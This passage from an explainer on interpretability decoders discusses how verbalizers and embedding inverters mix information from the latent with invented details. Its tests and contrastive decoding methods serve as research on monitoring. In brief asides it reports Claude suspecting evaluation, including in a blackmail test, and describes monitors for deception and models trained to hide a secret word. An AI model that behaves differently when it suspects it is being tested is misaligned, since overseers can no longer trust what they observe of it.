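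That detail was correct, but it may not have come from the activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had also learned about the Oxford study, and its language prior could have supplied the name. The name is useful either way to someone who wants to know what is wrong with Haiku, but it is much weaker evidence that Haiku was representing the study at that moment.

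## Which words and claims are most often invented?

A language prior influences every word a decoder writes, but only some of those words are likely to be wrong. Calling a word "affected by the prior" can therefore mean either that the prior supplies most of its probability or that the prior is likely to make it false.

Articles, prepositions and the ends of set phrases are affected mainly in the first sense. After "the United States of", a decoder hardly needs a latent to write "America". In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave five language models the first token of a two- to four-token concept, such as "black hole", and a sentence that pointed to the concept indirectly. The models wrote the rest correctly 89.9% of the time. The sentence must have helped, since "black" could just as well lead to "black coffee", but the models completed the phrase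 from words alone.

These words are rarely wrong, and a wrong one seldom matters, since "in 1519" and "during 1519" mean the same thing. But "not", "before" and "after" are also short, common words, and an error in one of them can reverse a claim.

Names, numbers, dates, quotations and specific attributes are affected in the second sense. Many alternatives fit the sentence equally well, but each changes the claim, so the decoder needs information from the latent to choose correctly.

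### One sentence, word by word

Suppose an activation encodes that a text concerns a purge in Korea's Joseon period, but not the purge's date. A verbalizer writes, "The text describes a purge under the Joseon dynasty in 1519." The probabilities below are hypothetical. Each is conditional on the earlier words, and the information gain is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first.

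| Word | Probability without the latent | Probability with the latent | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| text | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| describes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| a | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| purge | 0.001 | 0.256 | 8 |
| under | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Joseon | 0.002 | 0.512 | 8 |
| dynasty | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| in | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1519 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

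"Purge" and "Joseon" come almost entirely from the latent. The second "the" also has a positive gain, even though it is an article. Without the latent, "a purge under" might well continue with "Stalin", which takes no article. The latent makes "Stalin" unlikely and so makes "the" more likely.

"Dynasty" and "1519" both have a gain of zero, but only the date is risky. "Dynasty" has a probability of 0.95, and an alternative such as "kings" would mean nearly the same thing. The date has a probability of only 0.30. The main alternatives are 1498, 1504 and 1545, the years of other well-known Joseon purges, and each would change the claim. If these probabilities match how often each date occurs in the texts, the date is wrong 70% of the time.

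The risk is therefore high when a word's gain is low and the remaining alternatives would change the claim, so a low gain alone is not enough to identify a risky word.

The gains in the table add up to 19 bits, so the latent makes the whole sentence about 524,000 times as probable. The sentence as a whole therefore depends heavily on the activation, but the date contributes none of the 19 bits.

### Themes, entities and details

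Accuracy falls as claims get more specific, at least in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions against the source texts and sort the claims by specificity. One claim about a theme was that the content concerned historical records of the Joseon dynasty, and one about an entity was that the text mentioned a Korean figure named Jungjong. Claims about details included supposed quotations.

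The researchers who ran the Carthage experiments report that 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28% of its claims about entities and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report, qualitatively, that claims about themes were more accurate than claims about specifics.

Haiku sometimes sorted claims into the wrong category, which could make the gap between themes and entities look smaller than it is. For example, if a fifth of the claims labeled as themes were really about entities, and a fifth of those labeled as entities were really about themes, true rates of 76% for themes and 16% for entities would be measured as 64% and 28%. Errors in judging truth could make the gap look larger instead, if Haiku accepted vague claims as true more readily. Entities and details differ by only four points, which Haiku's mistakes could easily account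 for.

These rates measure how often a claim is true of the text, not how often the activation supports it. A broad claim, such as that a text is formal historical prose, fits many texts and will often be right by luck. The rates are a useful guide to which claims a reader should doubt, but they don't measure how much the activation contained about each kind of claim.

### Recovering names from embeddings

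Embedding inverters offer a more exact test, because researchers can compare every recovered word with the original text.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) built Vec2Text, an inverter that writes a first guess at the text from its embedding. It then embeds the guess, compares the result with the original embedding, and rewrites the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original. It repeats this many times.

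In one Vec2Text example, the original text says that the German painter and glass artist Nabo Gass was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess was fluent and had his unusual name, his country and the month of his birth right, but it got the day, year and town wrong, giving 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second guess had the right year but the wrong day, and changed the town to "Egeland". The third was correct except for a missing comma.

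Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on clinical notes of up to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had inserted fake patient names where the real ones had been removed.

| Names recovered from clinical notes | First name | Last name | Full name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 40.0% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| After repeated correction | 94.2% | 95.3% | 89.2% |

If the decoder's first guess got first and last names right independently, it would get both right 11.1% of the time (0.40 × 0.278), close to the actual 10.8%. Getting the first name right apparently did little to help the decoder get the last name right. In a set phrase, by contrast, the first word nearly determines the rest.

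Vec2Text eventually recovered 89.2% of full names from the same embeddings, so the embeddings must have contained most of the names that its first guesses got wrong. The extra steps let it test guesses against the embedding but gave it no other access to the notes. A decoder that writes only once can therefore invent a name even when its latent specifies the correct one.

Some specific details could not be recovered this way. After correction, Vec2Text was best at generic medical words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at detailed descriptions such as "hypoxic" and the time a patient's ventilation stopped. It also turned the surname "Arntson" into "Arpson", much as the NLA turned "Grizzell" into similar-looking names.

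Decoders can also do the opposite and produce correct names in broken sentences. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes reconstructions of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, made without a correction step that improves the wording but moves the text's embedding further from the target. One result read "Congratulations St Lucie printing". Despite their poor grammar, such outputs often kept the subject of the email and its key names. In *ALGEN* (2025), reconstructions from an OpenAI embedding model also revealed organizations, countries and numbers.

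These are selected examples, but they fit the distinction between the two senses of "affected". Grammar depends mostly on the prior, so it gets worse when a method favors closeness to the embedding over fluent wording. The names come from the embedding, so they can remain intact.

### What compression loses first

Some language models save memory by replacing earlier text with a smaller number of "gist tokens", whose vectors summarize it. The model then writes from these vectors instead of the original text. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives an early example of how this can lose details. A model had to choose a news title's category from a list in its compressed instructions, and it answered "Culture" when the category on the list was "Arts & Culture".

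A compressed latent can hold enough information to answer questions about a topic but still lack the exact words. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, tested this kind of compression on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With one gist token for every four tokens of text, their best design scored 60.6 on questions about retrieved documents, compared with 61.8 without compression. On tests of exact recall, the score fell from 93.9 to 40.6.

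They then checked whether surprising information disappears first. They took documents about one subject and inserted a sentence giving that subject's "special food" or a special eight-digit number. In a second version, the sentence was about "Mr. Tree", who had nothing to do with the documents. The table shows how often the model recalled the food or number.

| Text tokens per gist token | Food, document's subject | Food, Mr. Tree | Number, document's subject | Number, Mr. Tree |
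|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.8% | 89.6% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| 8 | 50.7% | 35.8% | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| 16 | 26.0% | 18.0% | 26.3% | 20.9% |
| 32 | 19.6% | 16.8% | 17.2% | 16.6% |

With mild compression, it made no difference whether a fact was about Mr. Tree or the main subject. At a compression ratio of 8, the model lost the fact about Mr. Tree's food considerably more often than the same kind of fact about the main subject. At 32, it lost most of the facts about either one, so the gap shrank again. Surprise therefore matters most when the latent can hold some of the details but not all.

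The test varies how well the sentence fits its surroundings, not how rare the food or number is. It counts failures of recall without recording what the model wrote instead, so it is better evidence about missing information than about invention.

Deng and colleagues also trained separate decoders to recover the original tokens from the gist tokens. At a compression ratio of 4, a full Llama model recovered 77.3% of them and a single-layer decoder recovered 53.9%. At a ratio of 32, they recovered 10.0% and 5.1%. The larger decoder may have extracted more information from the gist tokens or guessed better from its stronger language prior. Either way, the low scores at 32 suggest that the gist tokens had lost most of the exact wording.

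### Why unusual facts become usual ones

A decoder needs more evidence to write an unusual fact than a usual one. Suppose that training texts mention Erlangen 64 times as often as Ebingen in sentences like the one about Nabo Gass. Without evidence from the embedding, a greedy decoder choosing between the two will write "Erlangen". It will write "Ebingen" only if the embedding favors it by more than 64 to 1, which is 6 bits of evidence.

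Training may also put less pressure on the encoder to preserve an unusual fact. A detail that appears in one text out of 1,024 takes 10 bits to specify, but it is so rare that it adds only about 0.01 bits to the average text. A detail that appears in half of all texts takes 1 bit to specify and adds 0.5 bits to the average. If a model trained to predict text can't store everything, dropping the rare detail raises its average loss less than dropping the common one. This could help explain what happened to Mr. Tree, though Deng and colleagues did not test it.

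The decoding method determines whether the decoder also replaces usual details with unusual ones. Suppose 900 texts contain the usual value of some detail and 100 contain an unusual one, and the latent doesn't distinguish them. A greedy decoder makes all its errors on the unusual facts, as with the green bananas. A decoder that samples in proportion to the true frequencies gets 90 of the 100 unusual facts wrong and 90 of the 900 usual ones. With this decoder, an unusual fact has a 90% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for a usual one.

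An NLA samples at temperature 1, so we should expect some errors in both directions. The invented white jacket in the description of the carrot poem is far from the most predictable detail to find there.

Measurements of how word rarity affects recovery mostly agree with this account. Morris and colleagues found that Vec2Text generally recovered words better when they were common in its training text. It still recovered some words that never appeared there, probably by assembling them from familiar tokens. The main exceptions among common tokens were parentheses and dashes, which it often got wrong. The prior affects these only in the first sense, since a misplaced dash rarely changes a claim.

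A decoder can recover rare text when the latent encodes it strongly enough. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results for Vec2Text and then tested it on leaked passwords. A typical password was "lamborghin1", where ordinary spelling would suggest a final "i". Vec2Text recovered a fraction of even the hard passwords. A language prior would almost never produce one of these by itself, so the embedding must have supplied it.

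A text can be unusual in its wording as well as its facts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same kind of inverter on newer commercial embeddings. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters and counted exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The results below are for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

| Type of text | Recovered exactly |
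|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 24.5% |
| The same general instructions, paraphrased | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% |

Many health questions follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of", which a decoder can largely complete from its prior. The inverter recovered fewer words from paraphrases of the general instructions, which kept the meaning but changed the wording. Recovery also dropped with both of the other embedding models in the study.

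The results fit the idea that ordinary wording is easier to recover, but other explanations are possible. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the inverter without an embedding, so they can't separate the prior's contribution from the embedding's. They trained each inverter only once, and texts with the same number of characters can contain different numbers of tokens. Overall similarity was above 87 out of 100 for every type of prose, but they note that this measure doesn't establish whether names and numbers were correct.

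### Position in the text

Deng and colleagues compressed text in segments and found that the model predicted the first words of each segment worst. *UniGist* (2025) reports the same pattern. At the start of a segment, the model has only a compressed version of the earlier text. Later in the segment, it can also use the uncompressed words just before the one it is predicting, and its loss becomes similar to that of a model without compression.

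A conditioned decoder similarly has few earlier words to predict from at the start of its output, so it depends more on the latent. Later words are easier to predict once the earlier ones have fixed the topic.

These measurements come from predicting a text whose earlier words are correct, so they don't mean that a decoder's later words are more reliable. If a decoder has invented "1519", it becomes very likely to name the king who reigned in that year, even if the purge took place in 1545.

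Long strings of unpredictable characters are a special case because each character needs its own information. Deng and colleagues asked models to recall random 32-digit identifiers. Models with compressed memory got the whole identifier right less than half as often as they got the first four digits right. Without compression, accuracy barely changed along the string. A small error rate per digit can cause such a drop. If a model gets each of the last 28 digits right 97.5% of the time, it gets all 28 right only 49% of the time.

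The length of the source text matters too, because the latent often has a fixed size. Vec2Text exactly recovered 60.9% of web passages of about 32 tokens from embeddings by OpenAI's ada-002 model, but only 8.0% of passages averaging 81 tokens.

The least reliable part of the output varies. In an NLA description, the paragraph about the final token usually comes last and accounts for most of the reconstruction, so the end may be more accurate than the middle.

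### Nouns, verbs and numbers

Little evidence supports ranking parts of speech by how often decoders invent them. The categories that Morris and colleagues used for clinical notes mix parts of speech. For example, "arrived" and "progress" both count as clinical events. Elaasar and Lopes did not score names, numbers or keywords separately.

Models don't always lose numbers first. At a ratio of 8, the models that Deng and colleagues tested recalled eight-digit numbers more often than foods, although an arbitrary eight-digit number takes almost 27 bits to specify. At 16, they recalled the two about equally often when the sentence concerned the main subject, and at 32 they recalled foods slightly more often. These results cover only one kind of noun and one kind of number, so they can't support a general ranking.

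Part of speech may also be the wrong way to sort these words. "Dynasty" and "Jungjong" are both nouns, but a decoder can usually predict "dynasty" after "Joseon", while it needs information about the particular text to predict "Jungjong" after "King". An adjective such as "French" can be just as risky as a name if the latent encodes a writer's profession but not her nationality. A more useful study would compute each word's information gain and check whether the source supports the claim the word appears in, then compare parts of speech among words with similar gains.

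## How can a reader tell what came from the latent and what came from the prior?

A reader who sees only a description can't compute the information gain of "Jungjong", but someone who can run the decoder can change its input and see which details change. The easiest of these tests takes one extra description, and the hardest involves training new models.

### Replace the latent

The simplest test is to run the decoder again with random noise, the average of many latents, or another example's latent in place of the original. A detail that stays the same probably came from the prior, unless the other example happens to share it. Researchers used this test to show that some EEG decoders scored as well on noise as on brain recordings.

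A detail that changes when we replace the latent is harder to interpret. If we use noise, a decoder that never received noise in training may produce nonsense, which removes invented and supported details alike. An average latent can cause the same problem if it resembles no real latent. Another example's latent avoids this, but it usually changes the topic as well. If we replace the latent for "Korean dynastic history" with one for French cooking, "King Jungjong" disappears, even though the original latent never specified him. A better replacement is the latent of another passage on Korean history that names a different king. If the decoder still writes "Jungjong", the name came from the prior.

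Lek and colleagues built a test from pairs of this kind, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model predicts who lent the book, first from the correct description and then from the description of the other sentence. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability it gives the right answer to the second. A description that mentions only a loan scores zero. In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. At 2.4 nats, the right answer is about 11 times as probable with the correct description as with the other. The score also rises when the other description makes the judge favor the wrong answer, so it doesn't measure only what the correct description adds.

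Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined the activations of three words of an analogy into a vector that should point to the fourth word. To rule out the possibility that the verbalizer was guessing the fourth word from the third alone, they also had it describe the third word's activation in place of the combined vector. In the analogies where that description never mentioned the fourth word, 77–82% of the descriptions of the combined vector still did.

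Replacement can also give a baseline for one kind of claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked how often NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test during ordinary sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. They found this in 2 of 50 sessions, both about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% rate as a rough noise level, and 10 of their 16 evaluations had rates above 5%.

A whole description can pass a replacement test even when many of its claims are wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training had worked, not that the descriptions were good.

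### Draw several descriptions from one latent

Another test is to sample several descriptions from the same latent. If "Jungjong" appears in one, "Sejong" in another and "Yeongjo" in a third, the decoder is guessing. The latent may still contain the name, since a decoder can fail to use information in its latent, but a reader has no reason to trust any of the three.

Agreement between samples is weaker evidence. Suppose again that the passages divide evenly among four kings and the latent doesn't distinguish them. One decoder gives each king a probability of 0.25. Another was trained mostly on texts about Sejong, so it gives him 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. We draw ten descriptions from each decoder.

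| Decoder | Chance that all ten name the same king | Chance that any one name is right |
|---|---|---|
| Even prior | About 1 in 260,000 | 25% |
| Sharp prior | 74% | 25% |

The second decoder usually passes the test, but its names are no more accurate. Lowering the temperature also makes the samples agree without adding any information. We could detect the sharp prior by drawing another ten descriptions from a passage that we know is about Jungjong. If those all name Sejong too, the earlier agreement is not evidence that the name came from the latent.

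Language models also repeat wrong answers across attempts at ordinary problems. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a problem that a model attempted eight times. Five attempts gave 4,193,821, and only three gave the correct answer, 2,851.

A second decoder with different training is a better check than another sample from the first, though the two can share a prior. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to rebuild a text from one of Llama 3's activations. The original text contained the phrase "released in the United States on May 2, 2003." Both models got the country right, but one dated the release to September 23, 2003, and the other to September 14, 2004. Their disagreement about the day and year correctly suggests caution, but they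 agreed on the wrong month. A model that received the activations for every token reproduced the date exactly.

### Compare each word's probability with and without the latent

If we have access to the decoder's probabilities, we can estimate information gain directly by scoring each word of a fixed description twice, once with the latent and once without it.

The difficulty is to find the probability without the latent, since most decoders never work without one. In theory, it is an average over many latents:

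p(word | context) = average of p(word | context, latent), weighted by p(latent | context).

The average over latents should weight each latent by how likely it is to lead to the text so far. Suppose that text is "The passage concerns Korean history under King", and the decoder gives "Jungjong" a probability of 0.25. An unweighted average over latents from all kinds of passages, including cooking and football, might give only 0.05, so "Jungjong" would appear to gain log₂(0.25/0.05), or about 2.3 bits. But latents about cooking rarely lead to this opening, so they should get almost no weight. If the average over latents about Korean history is also 0.25, the true gain is zero.

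Researchers can also train a second decoder to estimate the prior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when choosing how much to scale up activations before giving them to the verbalizer. For each scale, they compared the final loss after training on correct summaries with the loss after training on randomized ones, and chose the scale with the largest gap. They used the gap only for that choice, but a verbalizer trained on randomized summaries could also provide a baseline for individual words, because it can learn only what summaries usually look like.

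The same correction applies to yes-or-no questions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes StateWitness, which reads a model's activations and scores questions about deception by the margin between two fixed answers. If a system like this favored "yes" by 3 to 1 for every activation, that margin would carry no information about any particular one.

A positive gain doesn't make a word true. In Whisper, silence may raise the probability of "thanks for watching", although nobody said it.

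### Compare neighboring positions

With an activation verbalizer, a reader can also check whether a claim recurs across tokens, because each token in a text has its own activation to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim in the final token's description also appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true of the text. In practice, the researchers give more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several positions.

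Recurrence should filter out odd inventions such as the white jacket well, but it is less useful against predictable ones, because the same verbalizer, with the same prior, describes every position. Suppose all ten activations encode only Korean history, and each description independently names Jungjong with a probability of 0.25. If the final description names him, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.75⁹) that at least one of the nine earlier ones does too. Broad themes may also explain part of the result, since a claim such as "historical records" is easier to repeat than a quotation and more often true.

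A claim that appears only once can also be correct. In a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the NLA's descriptions didn't mention this suspicion even at tokens right next to those words.

### Give the two models different knowledge

Li and colleagues asked whether verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning information about the target model that isn't available from its input text. Their experiments vary the knowledge contained in the target and the verbalizer.

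The researchers studied two methods on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Ministral. LIT trains a verbalizer to answer questions and gives it the activations of every token in a text. Patchscopes uses a verbalizer without this training and gives it a single activation. It inserts the activation at each layer in turn, which produces 32 outputs for Llama, and a question counts as correctly answered if any of them contains the answer.

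Earlier studies had tested these methods with six categories of questions, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. The target reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name its currency. As a control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the verbalizer's model the text and the question, but no activations.

| Average accuracy | Text only, no activations | LIT | Patchscopes |
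|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral | 68% | 61% | 27% |

A verbalizer can therefore pass this benchmark by inferring the text's topic and answering from information stored in its own weights. The Patchscopes figures are unstable. Running the same Llama experiment in a different order raised the average to 49%, which is still below the control.

The activations contain enough of the text to make this shortcut possible. A separate model rebuilt the text almost word for word from all of its activations at one layer. An ordinary Llama model that read only the rebuilt text also averaged 64%.

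To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people with six attributes each, including a country and a favorite food. They trained the target on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The target then read only "My name is [name]", and the verbalizer had to supply that person's attributes.

There were three versions of the facts. In the original version, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version, both the names and the facts are made up, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria. The table shows, for Llama, how often each method named the right country.

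| Facts the target learned | Text only, no activations | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT probably reached 72% by getting the name from the latent and guessing a country that fits such a name, not by accessing the target's knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave it activations from the target with the shuffled facts, it named the original country 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. The text-only control may do worse than LIT on the original facts partly because it writes longer answers, and only the first 20 tokens count.

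Patchscopes did better on some shuffled attributes, scoring 24% for sports and 27% for board games. Li and colleagues traced this to Patchscopes having many attempts. They gave an ordinary Llama model the text and the question 32 times, without activations, and counted it as correct if any output was right. It scored 19% on both attributes.

They then trained the verbalizer on a larger fantasy world, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. LIT averaged 24% across the six attributes when the target had also learned these facts, and 27% when the target was an ordinary Llama model that had never seen them. Patchscopes scored 35% and 37% in the same two settings. The ordinary model had no information about these people, so the verbalizer must have supplied the answers itself. The scores don't measure how many facts the verbalizer remembered correctly, because random guesses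 would be right at least 10% of the time and Patchscopes gets many attempts.

In many cases, the facts may have been missing from the activations, so these experiments don't prove that the verbalizers ignored them. The fantasy target could complete sentences about its people, with 86% accuracy for countries, but a model can store a fact in its weights without computing it while processing a name. In the larger fantasy world, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations averaged only 25% accuracy.

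Other researchers have had some success with facts that the verbalizer never learned. *Activation Oracles* reports a similar test with 100 invented people and shuffled facts. On open-weight models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for a fully trained oracle. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%, but more varied training made no clear difference there. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes 12 models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. Verbalizers trained only on the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. However, the hints themselves might suggest the word, so a useful control would be to run the same text through the original model.

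### Why confidence is a poor guide

The decoder's probability for a word combines the prior and the information gain, so a high probability doesn't show which of them the word came from. If "Sejong" has a probability of 0.97, the prior might already have been 0.97, with no contribution from the latent, or it might have been 0.03, with the latent adding about 5 bits. Trusting high-probability words would be much less work, but it wouldn't distinguish these cases.

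In the sentence about the Joseon purge, the decoder gave "dynasty" a much higher probability than "purge", although only "purge" drew on the latent. The probability of "purge" was lower partly because other words could have started the same claim.

A reader can't tell from a decoder's probabilities whether a detail came from the latent or the prior, even if the decoder is well calibrated. Suppose 1,000 passages share the same latent and 970 of them are about Sejong. A calibrated decoder gives Sejong a probability of 0.97 for every passage, including the 30 about someone else.

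Confident wording is even less reliable. Li and colleagues gave LIT activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and asked for the official currency. When the question added that it "must be" the shekel, LIT answered that it was "indeed the Shekel". When a different question tentatively suggested the forint, LIT answered with the New Zealand dollar instead. A reader can therefore easily check any verbalizer that answers questions by asking again with a false suggestion. If the new answer follows the suggestion, there is little reason to trust the original one.

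How often a claim appears doesn't measure the target's confidence either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that if 20% of transcripts produce descriptions of a suspected test, this doesn't mean Claude thinks a test is 20% likely.

### Which tests need the right answer?

A reader can replace the latent, resample, score words or compare positions. The reader can also delete a claim or write a rival account, then measure the reconstruction. None of these tests needs ground truth. They can show that a claim depends on the latent or that the reconstructor uses the claim, but a claim can pass and still be false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* therefore assesses separately whether the reconstruction depends on each claim and whether the claim is true of the source.

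To judge whether a claim is true, researchers need the source or a fact they planted themselves. Lek and colleagues have to know who lent the book, and Li and colleagues have to know which country the target learned. For claims about a model's thinking, the source text isn't enough, so researchers have to create situations where they know what happened. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests of whether an NLA can reveal that a hint misled a model or that the model silently made something up. Scores on all their tests improved early in NLA training, but longer training lowered some of them.

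A test designed to run without ground truth must first be validated against some. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims were more often true by checking them against the texts. They could not check claims about what Claude was thinking this way, so recurrence may be a less reliable guide for those claims.

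## What reduces invention, and what does it cost?

A remedy has to suit the cause of the error. If the latent specifies Jungjong and the decoder writes "Sejong" anyway, a different way of choosing words may be enough. If the latent never held the name, we have to give the decoder more information or get it to write something vaguer. (Remedies for posterior collapse, such as word dropout, come earlier, because they keep training from emptying the latent in the first place.)

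### Subtracting the prior

Contrastive decoding runs the decoder twice for each word, once with its input and once without it, and favors words that the input made more probable. Both probabilities also depend on the words already written. Leaving those out of the notation, each word's score is

(1 + a) log p(word | latent) − a log p(word),

where a sets the strength of the contrast. This equals the word's ordinary log probability plus a times its information gain. Softmax then turns the scores into new probabilities.

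For the green banana in poor light, the prior favored yellow by 9 to 1 and the latent favored green by 5 to 1, which left "green" at 36%. With a = 1, the method counts the latent's evidence twice, so the odds become 25 to 9 in favor of green and "green" rises to 74%.

"Green" is the right answer for this picture but not for most pictures with this latent, because the captioner's prior was accurate. With the contrast, a greedy captioner writes "green" for all 140 pictures and is right 50 times, compared with 90 times without it. The same change would help on the plantation where half of the bananas are green, because the captioner's prior is too strong there.

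Contrastive decoding can also help when the decoder makes too little use of information in the latent. Suppose the prior gives Sejong 50%, Yeongjo and Jeongjo 20% each, and Jungjong 10%. The latent clearly specifies Jungjong, but the decoder gives him only 25%, with 45% for Sejong and 15% for each of the others. With a = 1, contrastive decoding raises Jungjong to 50% and lowers Sejong to 32%, so a greedy decoder now writes the correct name.

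Contrastive decoding can't supply information missing from the latent. If the latent contains no information about the king, both runs give the same probabilities. The score is then (1 + a) log p(word) − a log p(word) = log p(word), which is the prior again, so Sejong stays at 50% however large we make a.

### Contrastive decoding for text

An early method subtracts part of the prior's log probability only when the decoder's entropy passes a threshold. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) proposed it in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* after studying BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. They found that entropy was higher on average at the first word of an invented passage than at supported words (3.1 against 2.4 for the stronger of two models).

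The benefit was small. One automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the weaker model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for the stronger one, but another fell for both. The researchers trust the first more because its developers trained it on this kind of summary. Subtracting the prior at every word reduced overlap with the reference summaries by about 3%, compared with 1% for the selective version. Some of that loss may be harmless, since most of these references contain details that the article doesn't support.

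Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied the contrast to language models that receive a document in their prompt. They reported a 14.3% gain in the factuality of LLaMA's summaries, and the method worked especially well when the document contradicted what the model had learned.

The choice of baseline also matters. If a summary opens with "Jungjong", before any word has stated the topic, the name is much more probable than under a general prior just because the article is about Korea. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) instead compares each word's probability with its probability in texts on the same topic, so a name that only the topic suggests gains no probability over the baseline. The paper reports more faithful summaries on the same BBC collection.

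*CoCoA* (2025) points out that a fixed strength causes trouble when the document and the model already agree. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, for example, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. It correctly answered "Michael Gambon" both with and without a passage that named him. Three contrastive methods, including two that adjust their strength at every word, changed the answer to "Richard Harris".

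Their own method mostly chooses between the two runs instead of mixing them. If the runs agree and the one without the passage has high confidence, it keeps that run's answer. Otherwise it uses the run with the passage, unless that run has low confidence, in which case it uses a contrastive method. This happened for 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing the contrastive step hardly changed accuracy in a small test.

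The method still has trouble with misleading passages. On 100 questions with such passages, Llama 3.1 answered 50% correctly without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with the method. The method also relies on a model that can often answer without the passage. An activation verbalizer can't do the equivalent, because the activation is its only source of information about the particular text.

### Contrastive decoding for pictures

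When the input is a picture, the second run usually receives a damaged copy. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) adds noise to the image, on the theory that the model will then rely on its prior. On one set of difficult yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, the method raised the accuracy of the model InstructBLIP from 70.6% to 75.1%.

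Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found two other explanations for such gains. One is that the contrast makes the model say "yes" more often. When another model, LLaVA-1.5, said "yes" too rarely on a set of questions, the contrast raised its "yes" answers from 39% to 46% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a set where it already said "yes" too often, its "yes" answers rose from 54% to 63% and its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

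The second explanation is a filter that these methods apply to keep out absurd words. At the usual setting, it removes any word less than a tenth as probable as the top choice. In one example, when asked whether a picture showed a cell phone, the model gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. The cutoff is 9.12%, so the filter removes "Yes" and sampling always gives the correct answer, "No", without any help from the contrast.

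In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the test to captions. They used 500 pictures to compare two contrastive methods against the filter alone and against greedy decoding. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5.

| How the model chooses words | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% |
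| Sampling, contrast with a noisy image, filter | 57.2% |
| Sampling, contrast with the least useful image vectors, filter | 51.8% |
| Sampling, filter only | 53.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

Greedy decoding did best here and on the other two models the researchers tested. When they replaced the noisy-image adjustment with random numbers of similar size, the rate was 51.4%, lower than with the real adjustment.

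When the model wrongly said that an object was present, the noisy-image method pushed it further toward "yes" in 96.5% of cases. Part of the problem is that the noisy run is a poor stand-in for the prior. The model's activations in that run still distinguished present from absent objects fairly well, so subtracting it also removes some visual evidence.

Not every version fails. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) left the filter out and had LLaVA-1.5 pick the object in a picture from five options. Without contrast, the model was right for 71.1% of 2,000 pictures. The first three number columns are for a = 1.

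| Second run receives | Errors corrected | Errors added | Accuracy | Accuracy at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy image | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| A misleading instruction | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| The least useful image vectors | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
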